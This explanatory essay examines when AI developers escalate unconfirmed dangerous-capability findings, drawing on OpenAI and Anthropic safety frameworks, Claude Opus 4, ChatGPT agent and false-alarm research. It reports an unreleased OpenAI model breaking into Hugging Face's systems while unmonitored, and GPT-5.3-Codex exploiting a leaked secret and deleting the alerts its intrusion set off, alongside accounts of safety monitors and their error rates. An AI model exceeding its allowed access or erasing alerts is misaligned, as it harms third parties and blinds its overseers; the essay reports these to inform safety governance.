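# When to Escalate a Dangerous-Capability Finding Before It Is Confirmed

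## What escalation means and where it falls in a model's development

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without a person guiding each step. The first result is often ambiguous. A model may have scored higher than anyone expected on one test, or its performance may have worried an outside specialist, but the longer tests that would resolve the uncertainty have not started. The test team must then decide whether to take the result to senior decision-makers now or run more tests first.

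Fuller testing can take weeks or months. Meanwhile, engineers keep training the model, colleagues may already be using it, and a release date may be close. If the team escalates immediately, it may hold back a harmless model, but waiting may leave a dangerous one running without the protections it needs.

Escalation means passing a test finding to people with authority to restrict, pause or protect a model, and it includes the protective steps that follow. It starts with a preliminary signal, which is a test result or expert judgement suggesting, before fuller testing, that a model may have a dangerous capability. Confirmation is the developer's formal conclusion, after further tests, about whether the model has reached a capability threshold. This threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. If the model turns out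 to be below the threshold, the escalation was a false alarm.

### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice among the industry body's member developers, covers tests that vary widely in speed and in the strength of the evidence they provide.

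The quickest kind of test is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that software can score. For example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark consists of questions about biology, chemistry and computer security knowledge that could interest a malicious actor. A developer can rerun a benchmark at each checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model or a scheduled point for testing it during development. But the score often gives only partial insight into what the model can do.

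In an expert-led assessment, specialists probe the model themselves and follow up whatever looks promising. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when experts tested the company's Astra model against a hardened web browser that year, it found previously unknown flaws and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people. Novices might attempt simulated versions of the main steps towards a weapon, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. Both methods take longer than a benchmark and need skilled people throughout, but they test something closer to the harm in question.

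The first result tends to be the weakest evidence. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a low score on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Low scores can also mislead, because a model may be able to do more with better prompting, tools, training or effort than it shows in a test. Testers call this difference the elicitation gap, and it is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability.

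A model may pass a test of a skill that experts had regarded as a bottleneck, a step that would otherwise stop an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum says the developer could then put precautionary safeguards in place or send the model on to heavier testing, but it does not rank these options.

### How safety frameworks tie thresholds to safeguards

Developers have written policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, to settle part of this in advance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the general design, in which a company assesses its models' risks, sets risk thresholds beforehand, commits to specific protections at each threshold, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those protections are not in place.

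METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with a published policy as of December 2025. The policies share a design, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of them and capability thresholds in nine. At the other three companies, a test team would have no threshold to confirm a finding against.

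Three of these frameworks matter most for timing. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and built it around "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path.

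A developer can also set an alert threshold, a lower test result that triggers a response before the model reaches the capability threshold. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety margin.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model could reach High by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. It could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world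 systems, with no human involved.

For the timing of an escalation, the levels differ mainly in when safeguards are due. At High, OpenAI must have security controls around the model during development, but most of the protections against misuse can wait until just before outside customers get access. At Critical, it also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. The 2025 framework went further and required OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted at the time that this left the response to Critical unspecified. A possible High result in the middle of training therefore leaves some time for more tests, while a possible Critical result immediately bears on the development work under way.

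OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so the details may shift.

### Who recommends and who decides

At OpenAI, a finding starts with the staff who run the automated tests. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results, along with anything that should affect how a reader interprets them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company.

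The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not and recommend nothing further, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean expert testing, an outside evaluator or a laboratory study. o3 and o4-mini were the first models to go through this version of the process. OpenAI reported in their system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, that the group placed both below High in all three areas.

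The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision, and may do so without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Company leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board may reverse a decision.

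The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence, which eases the test team's dilemma a little. A team can escalate an unconfirmed result and still get the longer tests.

The framework is much vaguer about timing. It ties the Capabilities Report to an upcoming deployment and doesn't set a number of days between a worrying score and the report. It has a fast track for risks that develop rapidly, but someone has to request it. OpenAI has a strict deadline for responding to alerts about a running model's behaviour, but no comparable rule for high scores on capability tests. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that a highest-priority monitoring alert is a false positive, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

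Escalation also depends on having people who assess the model's risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Five dates on one timeline

Whether an escalation came early or late depends on the order of five dates. The table gives these dates for two versions of the same case. In the first, the team raises its finding the day after the signal, and in the second, it waits for confirmation. The day numbers are invented, including the 14 days it takes to put safeguards in place once decision-makers know of the finding.

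| Date | What happens | Raised at once | Raised on confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | A test or an expert first suggests the capability | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Escalation | The finding reaches people who can act on it | Day 1 | Day 30 |
| First exposure to risk | Someone could first misuse or steal the model, or the model could first do damage itself | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Safeguards working | The protections for that threshold are in force | Day 15 | Day 44 |
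| Confirmation | The developer formally concludes that the model has or has not reached the threshold | Day 30 | Day 30 |

Lead time is the time between escalating a finding and the date on which the developer confirms it, or would have confirmed it. It is 29 days for the team that escalated at once and zero for the team that waited. If the model is dangerous, it runs without adequate safeguards for 5 days with the first team (day 10 to day 15) and 34 days with the second (day 10 to day 44). The 29-day difference equals the lead time. Each day of lead time removes a day of unprotected exposure. Once there is enough lead time for the safeguards to be ready before exposure starts, more adds no protection.

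The team that waited has made a late trigger, which is an escalation that comes after a model has been exposed to risk without the safeguards it needed. The prompt team avoided that but still left a five-day gap, because safeguards take time to build. Its safeguards were running on day 15, before anyone knew whether the model had reached the threshold. This is called provisional activation. If the tests on day 30 clear the model, the company will have applied safeguards it did not need.

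### Exposure can begin before release

Of the five dates, the first exposure to risk is the hardest to place because it depends on the kind of harm. If the concern is a novice using the model to make a known biological weapon, exposure starts mainly when outsiders get access or when a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If the model can attack computer systems on its own, exposure may start the first time engineers give it tools and a network connection. OpenAI separates the risk of malicious users from the risk that the model takes harmful actions nobody authorised, and points out that the second applies to internal development as much as to release.

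This happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking ability. The model responsible was unreleased, and OpenAI was not monitoring it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The exposure came during the kind of test that would normally produce a first signal, so even a team that reported its results within the hour would have been too late.

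OpenAI has since moved its controls to earlier stages. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring in all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that involve tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of that kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts safeguards by whether they apply to research, internal deployment or external deployment.

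### Telling, restricting and halting

People who disagree about when to escalate may have different acts in mind. Escalating can mean telling someone, which requires little beyond attention. It can mean applying restrictions that the company can later lift, such as cutting the model off from the internet, limiting which staff may use it, or monitoring everything it does. It can also mean halting all work on the model.

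OpenAI did some of each with Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the US administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). When to tell outsiders is a separate question from when to tell the developer's own leaders. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the restrictions: isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. Axios called this a "pause in its development", which a reader could easily take to mean that all work had stopped.

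A halt is much more disruptive than monitoring because the lost research time can't be recovered. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, and staff can switch it off if the finding proves unfounded. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, citing both the Hugging Face breach and Astra, and restarted it on 28 August.

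Keeping a model away from staff and networks also delays its first exposure, so safeguards can be ready in time even if they aren't built any faster. In the invented example, delaying internal use by five days would have closed the prompt team's gap entirely, without halting training.

One can consistently want a finding reported to the Safety Advisory Group the same day and want it confirmed before anyone stops a training run. OpenAI's 2025 framework already requires different amounts of evidence for different steps. Work on safeguards begins once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. A forecast that a model will reach Critical is enough to require extra protection during development. The instruction to halt development applies to a model that has reached Critical, and the framework does not specify what to do with a model that may have reached it.

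## The case for acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Some developers treat an unresolved finding as reason enough to act. In their view, a developer must apply the safeguards for a capability threshold until it has shown that the model is below that threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, requires stronger safeguards for a model that has reached a threshold and also for one that the company has not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it.

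The burden of proof matters only when test results are unclear. Wherever the burden lies, a team would add no safeguards if a model failed every biology task, and would add them if it passed every task and the experts were alarmed. When the results fall in between, a team that waits for confirmation would carry on as before, while a team following Anthropic's rule would add the safeguards and keep testing.

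### Why doubt might be enough

The argument for acting early is that leaving safeguards off a dangerous model can do much more harm than applying them unnecessarily. Unneeded safeguards annoy customers, but a company that omits necessary ones may not discover its mistake until there is a disease outbreak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives priority to biological weapons that could start a pandemic, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. Defences against such weapons are hard to build and an attack might come without warning, so Anthropic gives high priority to even a fairly modest increase in the risk.

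Safeguards also take a long time to build. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's biological safeguards drew on more than a year of work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started building its safeguards before it knew whether any model needed them, partly to have them ready and partly because it expected to keep fixing them. If a developer waits for confirmation before starting, the model may run for months without protection.

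Tests also tend to understate what a model can do, a problem called the elicitation gap, so developers have a reason to distrust reassuring scores. Anthropic found that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it, so the company waits longest when it most needs the answer. An alarming score can be wrong too. OpenAI warns that a model with web access may look up an answer it couldn't have worked out, which inflates its score.

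The measures a company takes when it cannot rule out a danger are provisional, and it can withdraw them if further tests clear the model. Without that limit, the argument for acting would prevent every release, because no developer can rule out every danger from any model.

The argument for acting before a danger is confirmed is strongest for filters and tighter security, and much weaker for halting development, where the main harm is lost time. Even filters can do harm that can't be reversed. A company can switch one off in an afternoon, but that doesn't make up for the six months in which it blocked a biologist's legitimate questions.

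### The warning before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of its earlier models had used ASL-2 safeguards, which include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to withstand persistent misuse and more capable thieves, such as organised criminals, but not a state that specifically targets the company. The relevant capability threshold is the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

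Anthropic had anticipated this when it released the preceding model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It concluded that ASL-2 was still appropriate for that model, but people in its trials had done somewhat better on weapons-related stand-in tasks with the model's help. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* warned of a "substantial probability" that the next model might need ASL-3. After the release, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Further tests could still show that Opus 4 didn't need them.

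### The results that left the question open

Tests did not rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4. The most direct test, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much.

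Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the 2.8 limit, and every participant had made critical mistakes, but Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out the danger. That seems fair, since the groups were small and each average had a range of 13 percentage points either way.

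The table compares Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Rule out below 0.50; rule in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule out below 0.50; rule in above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
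| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Opus 4 crossed the rule-in threshold on one virology task and scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on the other. It did slightly worse than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the knowledge questions. The image test was little help because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on it.

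Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 for ASL-2 even though the model landed in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where the company's own scheme called for more evaluation. It relied on the smaller uplift in the planning trial and on biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After three days with Opus 4, Deloitte's staff reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. "Cannot rule out" was a judgement about all of this evidence together rather than any single score, and another company could have judged the same evidence differently.

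The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision. They released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action" after ruling out the need for ASL-4.

### What Anthropic switched on

To prevent misuse, Anthropic ran Opus 4 with classifiers, separate language models that monitor its inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company also paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards) and offered exemptions to vetted customers with a legitimate need.

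Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft. Employees now needed a second person's approval to access the model's weights. Limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy a file as large as a model unnoticed. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions and moderately increase its computing costs.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. Around 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had acted before it had confirmed the danger, but for eleven months its main protection against misuse was missing from one route to its models.

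### Whether the question was ever settled

Anthropic kept the right to remove or adjust the ASL-3 measures if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its more advanced models posed. It didn't know how skilled an attacker would be, and experts disagreed about how much hands-on laboratory experience matters. Its tests also used safe stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, but it called the results ambiguous and noted that more powerful models are out before such studies finish.

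By then the provisional measure had become routine. Anthropic required ASL-3 for any model whose general capabilities matched or exceeded those of Opus 4, and used automated tests to make the comparison. It didn't repeat the expensive weapon-planning trial for its newer Opus 4.6, but saved it for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. Given this burden of proof, a company that has accepted the safeguards for its strongest models has little reason to pay for a study that would confirm they are needed, so the evidence that could settle the original question may never be gathered.

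Anthropic became more definite about later models. When it assessed Mythos 5 in 2026, it wrote that it would "treat the model as having" the ability to help make known weapons. It judged that the later Mythos 5.1 "has" that ability, though with some uncertainty. Both models are much more capable than Opus 4, so neither judgement settles whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold in May 2025.

The lead time for Opus 4 therefore has no clear end date. If Anthropic had waited for confirmation before applying ASL-3, the model would have gone without ASL-3 for at least nine months. Confirmation was also slow for the company's AI research threshold.

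### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its users. The company "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, and activated the safeguards for that level. It acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for High capability in this area.

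OpenAI's earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was a little better. OpenAI reasoned that each recent improvement might look minor by itself, but several together could carry a model over the threshold. This is a good reason not to judge a model only against the one before it, since a developer could approve ten small steps in a row without noticing that one of them had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the same worry about one of its own tests and refused to use it as strong evidence of safety, citing a "frog-boiling effect".

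ChatGPT agent's test results were as mixed as Anthropic's. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It set a new best result at correcting laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse their requests. They rated its knowledge close to a specialist's, but found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced attacker's work and thousands of dollars.

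These results fall well short of showing that the model could enable a novice to build a weapon. Fortune (2025) quoted a staff member who conceded that OpenAI couldn't "say for sure" that the model had this ability, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. *Risky Business*, a paper from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's decision to apply safeguards as good practice for other developers.

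OpenAI openly accepted that its monitoring would sometimes block safe exchanges, because it set the monitoring to catch as many dangerous ones as possible. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the more careful of its two monitors caught about 84% of the material it was supposed to catch, but about 35% of what it flagged should have been allowed. The share in everyday use could be quite different, but a false alarm about a model can lead to its users repeatedly having safe exchanges blocked.

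### When no new model can be ruled out

The main objection to the rule is that models improve faster than the tests. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

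If every new model falls into that zone, the rule always requires escalation, and executives who hear that the company can't rule out a dangerous capability learn nothing they couldn't have guessed before testing. OpenAI's publications show signs of this. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it repeated the ChatGPT agent statement almost word for word, and in 2026 it could not rule out the far more serious Critical level for Astra.

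The repetition also makes the finding less persuasive outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other developers and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case. Not knowing whether a model is dangerous may be a good reason for a company to protect that model, but it is hard to convince a competitor to act on that basis.

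Defenders of the rule can accept most of this. The rule decides what a company does while it lacks a good measurement, and it can do that even if every new model triggers it. If Anthropic can't tell whether its best models would help a novice make a weapon, that doubt makes the finding uninformative, but it is also the reason to keep the filters on. The alternative default would leave the filters off while the tests stayed inconclusive, and they have been inconclusive for a long time so far.

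For the biological safeguards of 2025, this reply seems right. Anthropic reported that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. The rule also still allowed models below the frontier to stay under the lower standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from a later generation than Opus 4, remained under ASL-2.

Acting before a danger is confirmed is harder to defend at higher thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 was far from the next biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It also concluded that Mythos 5 was below that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". If the company eventually can't rule that threshold out either, the required safeguards may be much more demanding. Anthropic has warned that it might be unable to put some of them in place alone, and cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against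 the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". If nobody can build a safeguard, a rule that requires it on suspicion is in effect a rule to stop. Stopping is costly and hard to reverse, so acting on suspicion would no longer be limited to inexpensive, reversible precautions.

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, partly for these reasons. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of a later Anthropic system card, the new version puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

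### "Treated as" and "has reached"

Critics complain that when a developer acts before a danger is confirmed, the usual wording for that action leaves the developer's commitments unclear. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company broke this promise when it released Opus 4. Whether it did depends partly on what counts as reaching ASL-3. If a provisional activation counts, the definition was due in May 2025. If only a confirmed finding counts, Anthropic could run models under ASL-3 for years before it had to define ASL-4.

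Anthropic didn't rely on that distinction. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered warning-sign tests, and that the current policy didn't include them.

*ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on that product's release, similarly complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls for High in place. The system card does mention additional security against theft of a version of the model without refusals. It is hard to tell from this whether treating a model as High means accepting everything that High requires.

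The developers answer that the cautious wording is accurate. Both companies stated openly that they had not established that their models had crossed the threshold, so writing "has reached" would have overstated what their tests showed. Anthropic's change from "treat" to "judge" between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggests that the company chooses these verbs with some care.

But more phrases are now in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a model that has "implemented mitigations for High capability" in cybersecurity, and a news report on Webull, an online trading platform, described Anthropic as "acting as though" its models had crossed a biological threshold. Anthropic described its own decision on Opus 4 in two ways, writing that its policy requires ASL-3 for any model it has not found to be far enough below the threshold, and also that the policy "allows" it to be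 more cautious than it needs to be. The difference matters because the company could drop ASL-3 whenever it liked if it was a choice, but only after clearing the model if it was a requirement. A developer could avoid most of this confusion by listing, on the day it activates the safeguards, which of the threshold's obligations it accepts and what result would end them.

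## The case for waiting until a finding is confirmed

A developer that waits for confirmation avoids any confusion between treating a model as if it has reached a capability threshold and concluding that it has. The developer's extra obligations start on the day it reaches that conclusion.

The argument for waiting is that a costly response should rest on evidence that would survive review. If a company halts a training run or restricts paying customers, somebody will ask why, and a single surprising score is a weak answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published with a coding model in February 2026, gives two examples of initial results that needed further checking. In two simulated attacks, a logging service in the test network exposed secrets by mistake. The model exploited it to get a password it was supposed to obtain by breaking faulty encryption, and to delete the alerts its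 intrusion had set off.

After OpenAI fixed the mistake and reran both tests, the model found the intended weakness in the encryption test but failed the other test. The first results were therefore right about only one of the two skills. Still, finding an unplanned way in is also a worrying skill, and OpenAI described both episodes as realistic attacker behaviour.

### What a false alarm costs

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without confirming that it was, so its safeguards give some idea of the harm a false alarm would do. One of them is an automated monitor that blocks risky requests and answers. On a hard set of examples, the monitor caught 88.8% of the answers it should have caught, but it was right about only 24.1% of the answers it flagged. For users' requests, the figures were 77.8% and 37.1%. OpenAI built the set from borderline cases and from attacks that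 an earlier monitor had missed, so the monitor probably makes fewer mistakes in everyday use.

False positives can make a company less safe as well as annoy its customers. OpenAI warns that they give its reviewers more work and can delay them in finding people who are actually malicious.

Security professionals are also likely to be affected, because testing a client's defences looks a lot like attacking them. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sends suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, although it expected this to affect a very small share of use. People who often need the advanced functions have to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also delayed full access through its API, which lets outside developers build the model into their own software and automate its use at scale. If GPT-5.3-Codex was in fact below High, these restrictions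 were unnecessary. But paying ChatGPT users had the model from the first day, so the restrictions were much less disruptive than cancelling the release would have been.

### Who asks for confirmation

Few people openly defend waiting as a general rule. The best-known critics of provisional activation have mostly complained that companies did too little. The case for waiting therefore comes largely from individual clauses in company policies and arguments that companies make for other purposes.

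Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contained one such clause. Its threshold for AI research applied once Anthropic could "determine" that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still requires a determination, but Anthropic can now base it on faster progress that it expects and has not yet observed.

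Parts of OpenAI's 2025 framework support waiting. Its Safety Advisory Group can recommend the safeguards for a capability threshold after determining that a model has crossed it, and tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". But under the framework, staff should also start work on safeguards before any formal finding.

OpenAI's framework sets its highest standard of proof for weakening safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI therefore asks for stronger evidence to relax safeguards than to prepare new ones, roughly the opposite of what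 a general rule of waiting would require.

### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

People who favour waiting also worry about false alarms. After three of them, executives may pay less attention to a safety team's fourth warning. Weather researchers have measured a similar effect with tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared the harm done by tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, using regression to separate the effect of false alarms from other influences on casualties. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate (a typical difference between areas) went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. Longer warning times reduced deaths by about as much as false alarms increased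 them, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters couldn't reduce casualties just by becoming quicker or slower to warn.

Survey results are more mixed. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But people's estimates of the false-alarm rate did not match the actual rate, which is odd if they were reacting to false alarms they remembered. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act.

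Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which is an advantage over surveys that rely on what people say about their own behaviour. But casualty figures can't show whether anyone ignored a warning because of earlier false alarms. The effect seems plausible, but it hasn't been established even for tornadoes.

None of these percentages carries over to an AI company. A family hearing a siren has minutes to decide and can't check the forecast, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can read the test results, question the people who ran the tests and order more. The family also soon learns whether a tornado came, whereas Anthropic still didn't know nine months later whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its biological threshold. A warning that is never shown to be false can't discredit the next one in quite the same way. Executives are more likely to start treating "we cannot rule it out" as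 a formality.

The comparison fits governments and competitors better, since they receive a short announcement and can't inspect most of the evidence. Anthropic struggled to persuade them, but it attributed this to the uncertainty of its findings and did not report that earlier false alarms had damaged its credibility.

### Competition and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Competition gives companies another reason to wait for confirmation. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 policy that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe. If a weak test result prompted the pause, the developer might also have given up its position over a danger that didn't exist.

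This argument was central to the rewrite. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Firstpost quotes the company as blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for dropping the commitment to pause.

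Anthropic cited its ambiguous findings, requirements it could hardly meet alone, and governments that had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. It considered defining the higher safety levels to be easy to satisfy, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic gave up its promise to stop unilaterally, but it did not start waiting for confirmation. It promised to maintain or improve the safeguards it had already activated against biological weapons, and it described its earlier precautionary decisions without regret.

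The competitive argument would also apply to a confirmed danger. A developer that pauses alone for a given time falls equally far behind whether it acts on a year of conclusive tests or on a hunch. Confirmation changes this only if it persuades competitors or governments to act too. Anthropic's tests were never clear enough to do that, and a company that waits for proof that strong may wait a very long time.

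Competitors also may not always press ahead. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, so a company can sometimes lead others to follow by going first. Every developer can also make the competitive argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none slows down, even when all would prefer to.

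In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying instead on arguments that seemed reasonable to the company. Relying on such arguments is a serious problem in a race, because a company that badly wants to continue will find it easier to believe that continuing is best for everyone. A fixed commitment protects against that, although it may also force the company to stop when stopping does no good.

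The competitive argument seems strongest against a long halt based on one or two ambiguous tests. It is much weaker against filters or closer monitoring, because a company can usually add those without falling far behind. Anthropic found the cost of its biological safeguards reasonable.

### Waiting to tell and waiting to act

Most of these arguments are about the downsides of responding to a finding, and they give a test team little reason to keep one to itself. The team can tell the chief executive about an ambiguous result without blocking any customers or giving competitors extra time. Telling decision-makers early also gives them time to prepare safeguards and pay for the longer tests, which reduces the downsides of waiting for the results.

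The risk of raising false alarms is the only worry that applies to telling executives about a finding as well as to acting on it, because executives have limited attention. But a team can report a finding without overstating it. Suppose the team reports that a model passed one of three tests, that the other two will finish in ten days, and that it wants no restrictions before then. If the model fails the remaining tests, the team's report will still have been accurate. The team would lose credibility much faster if it announced that the model was dangerous and then had to retract the claim.

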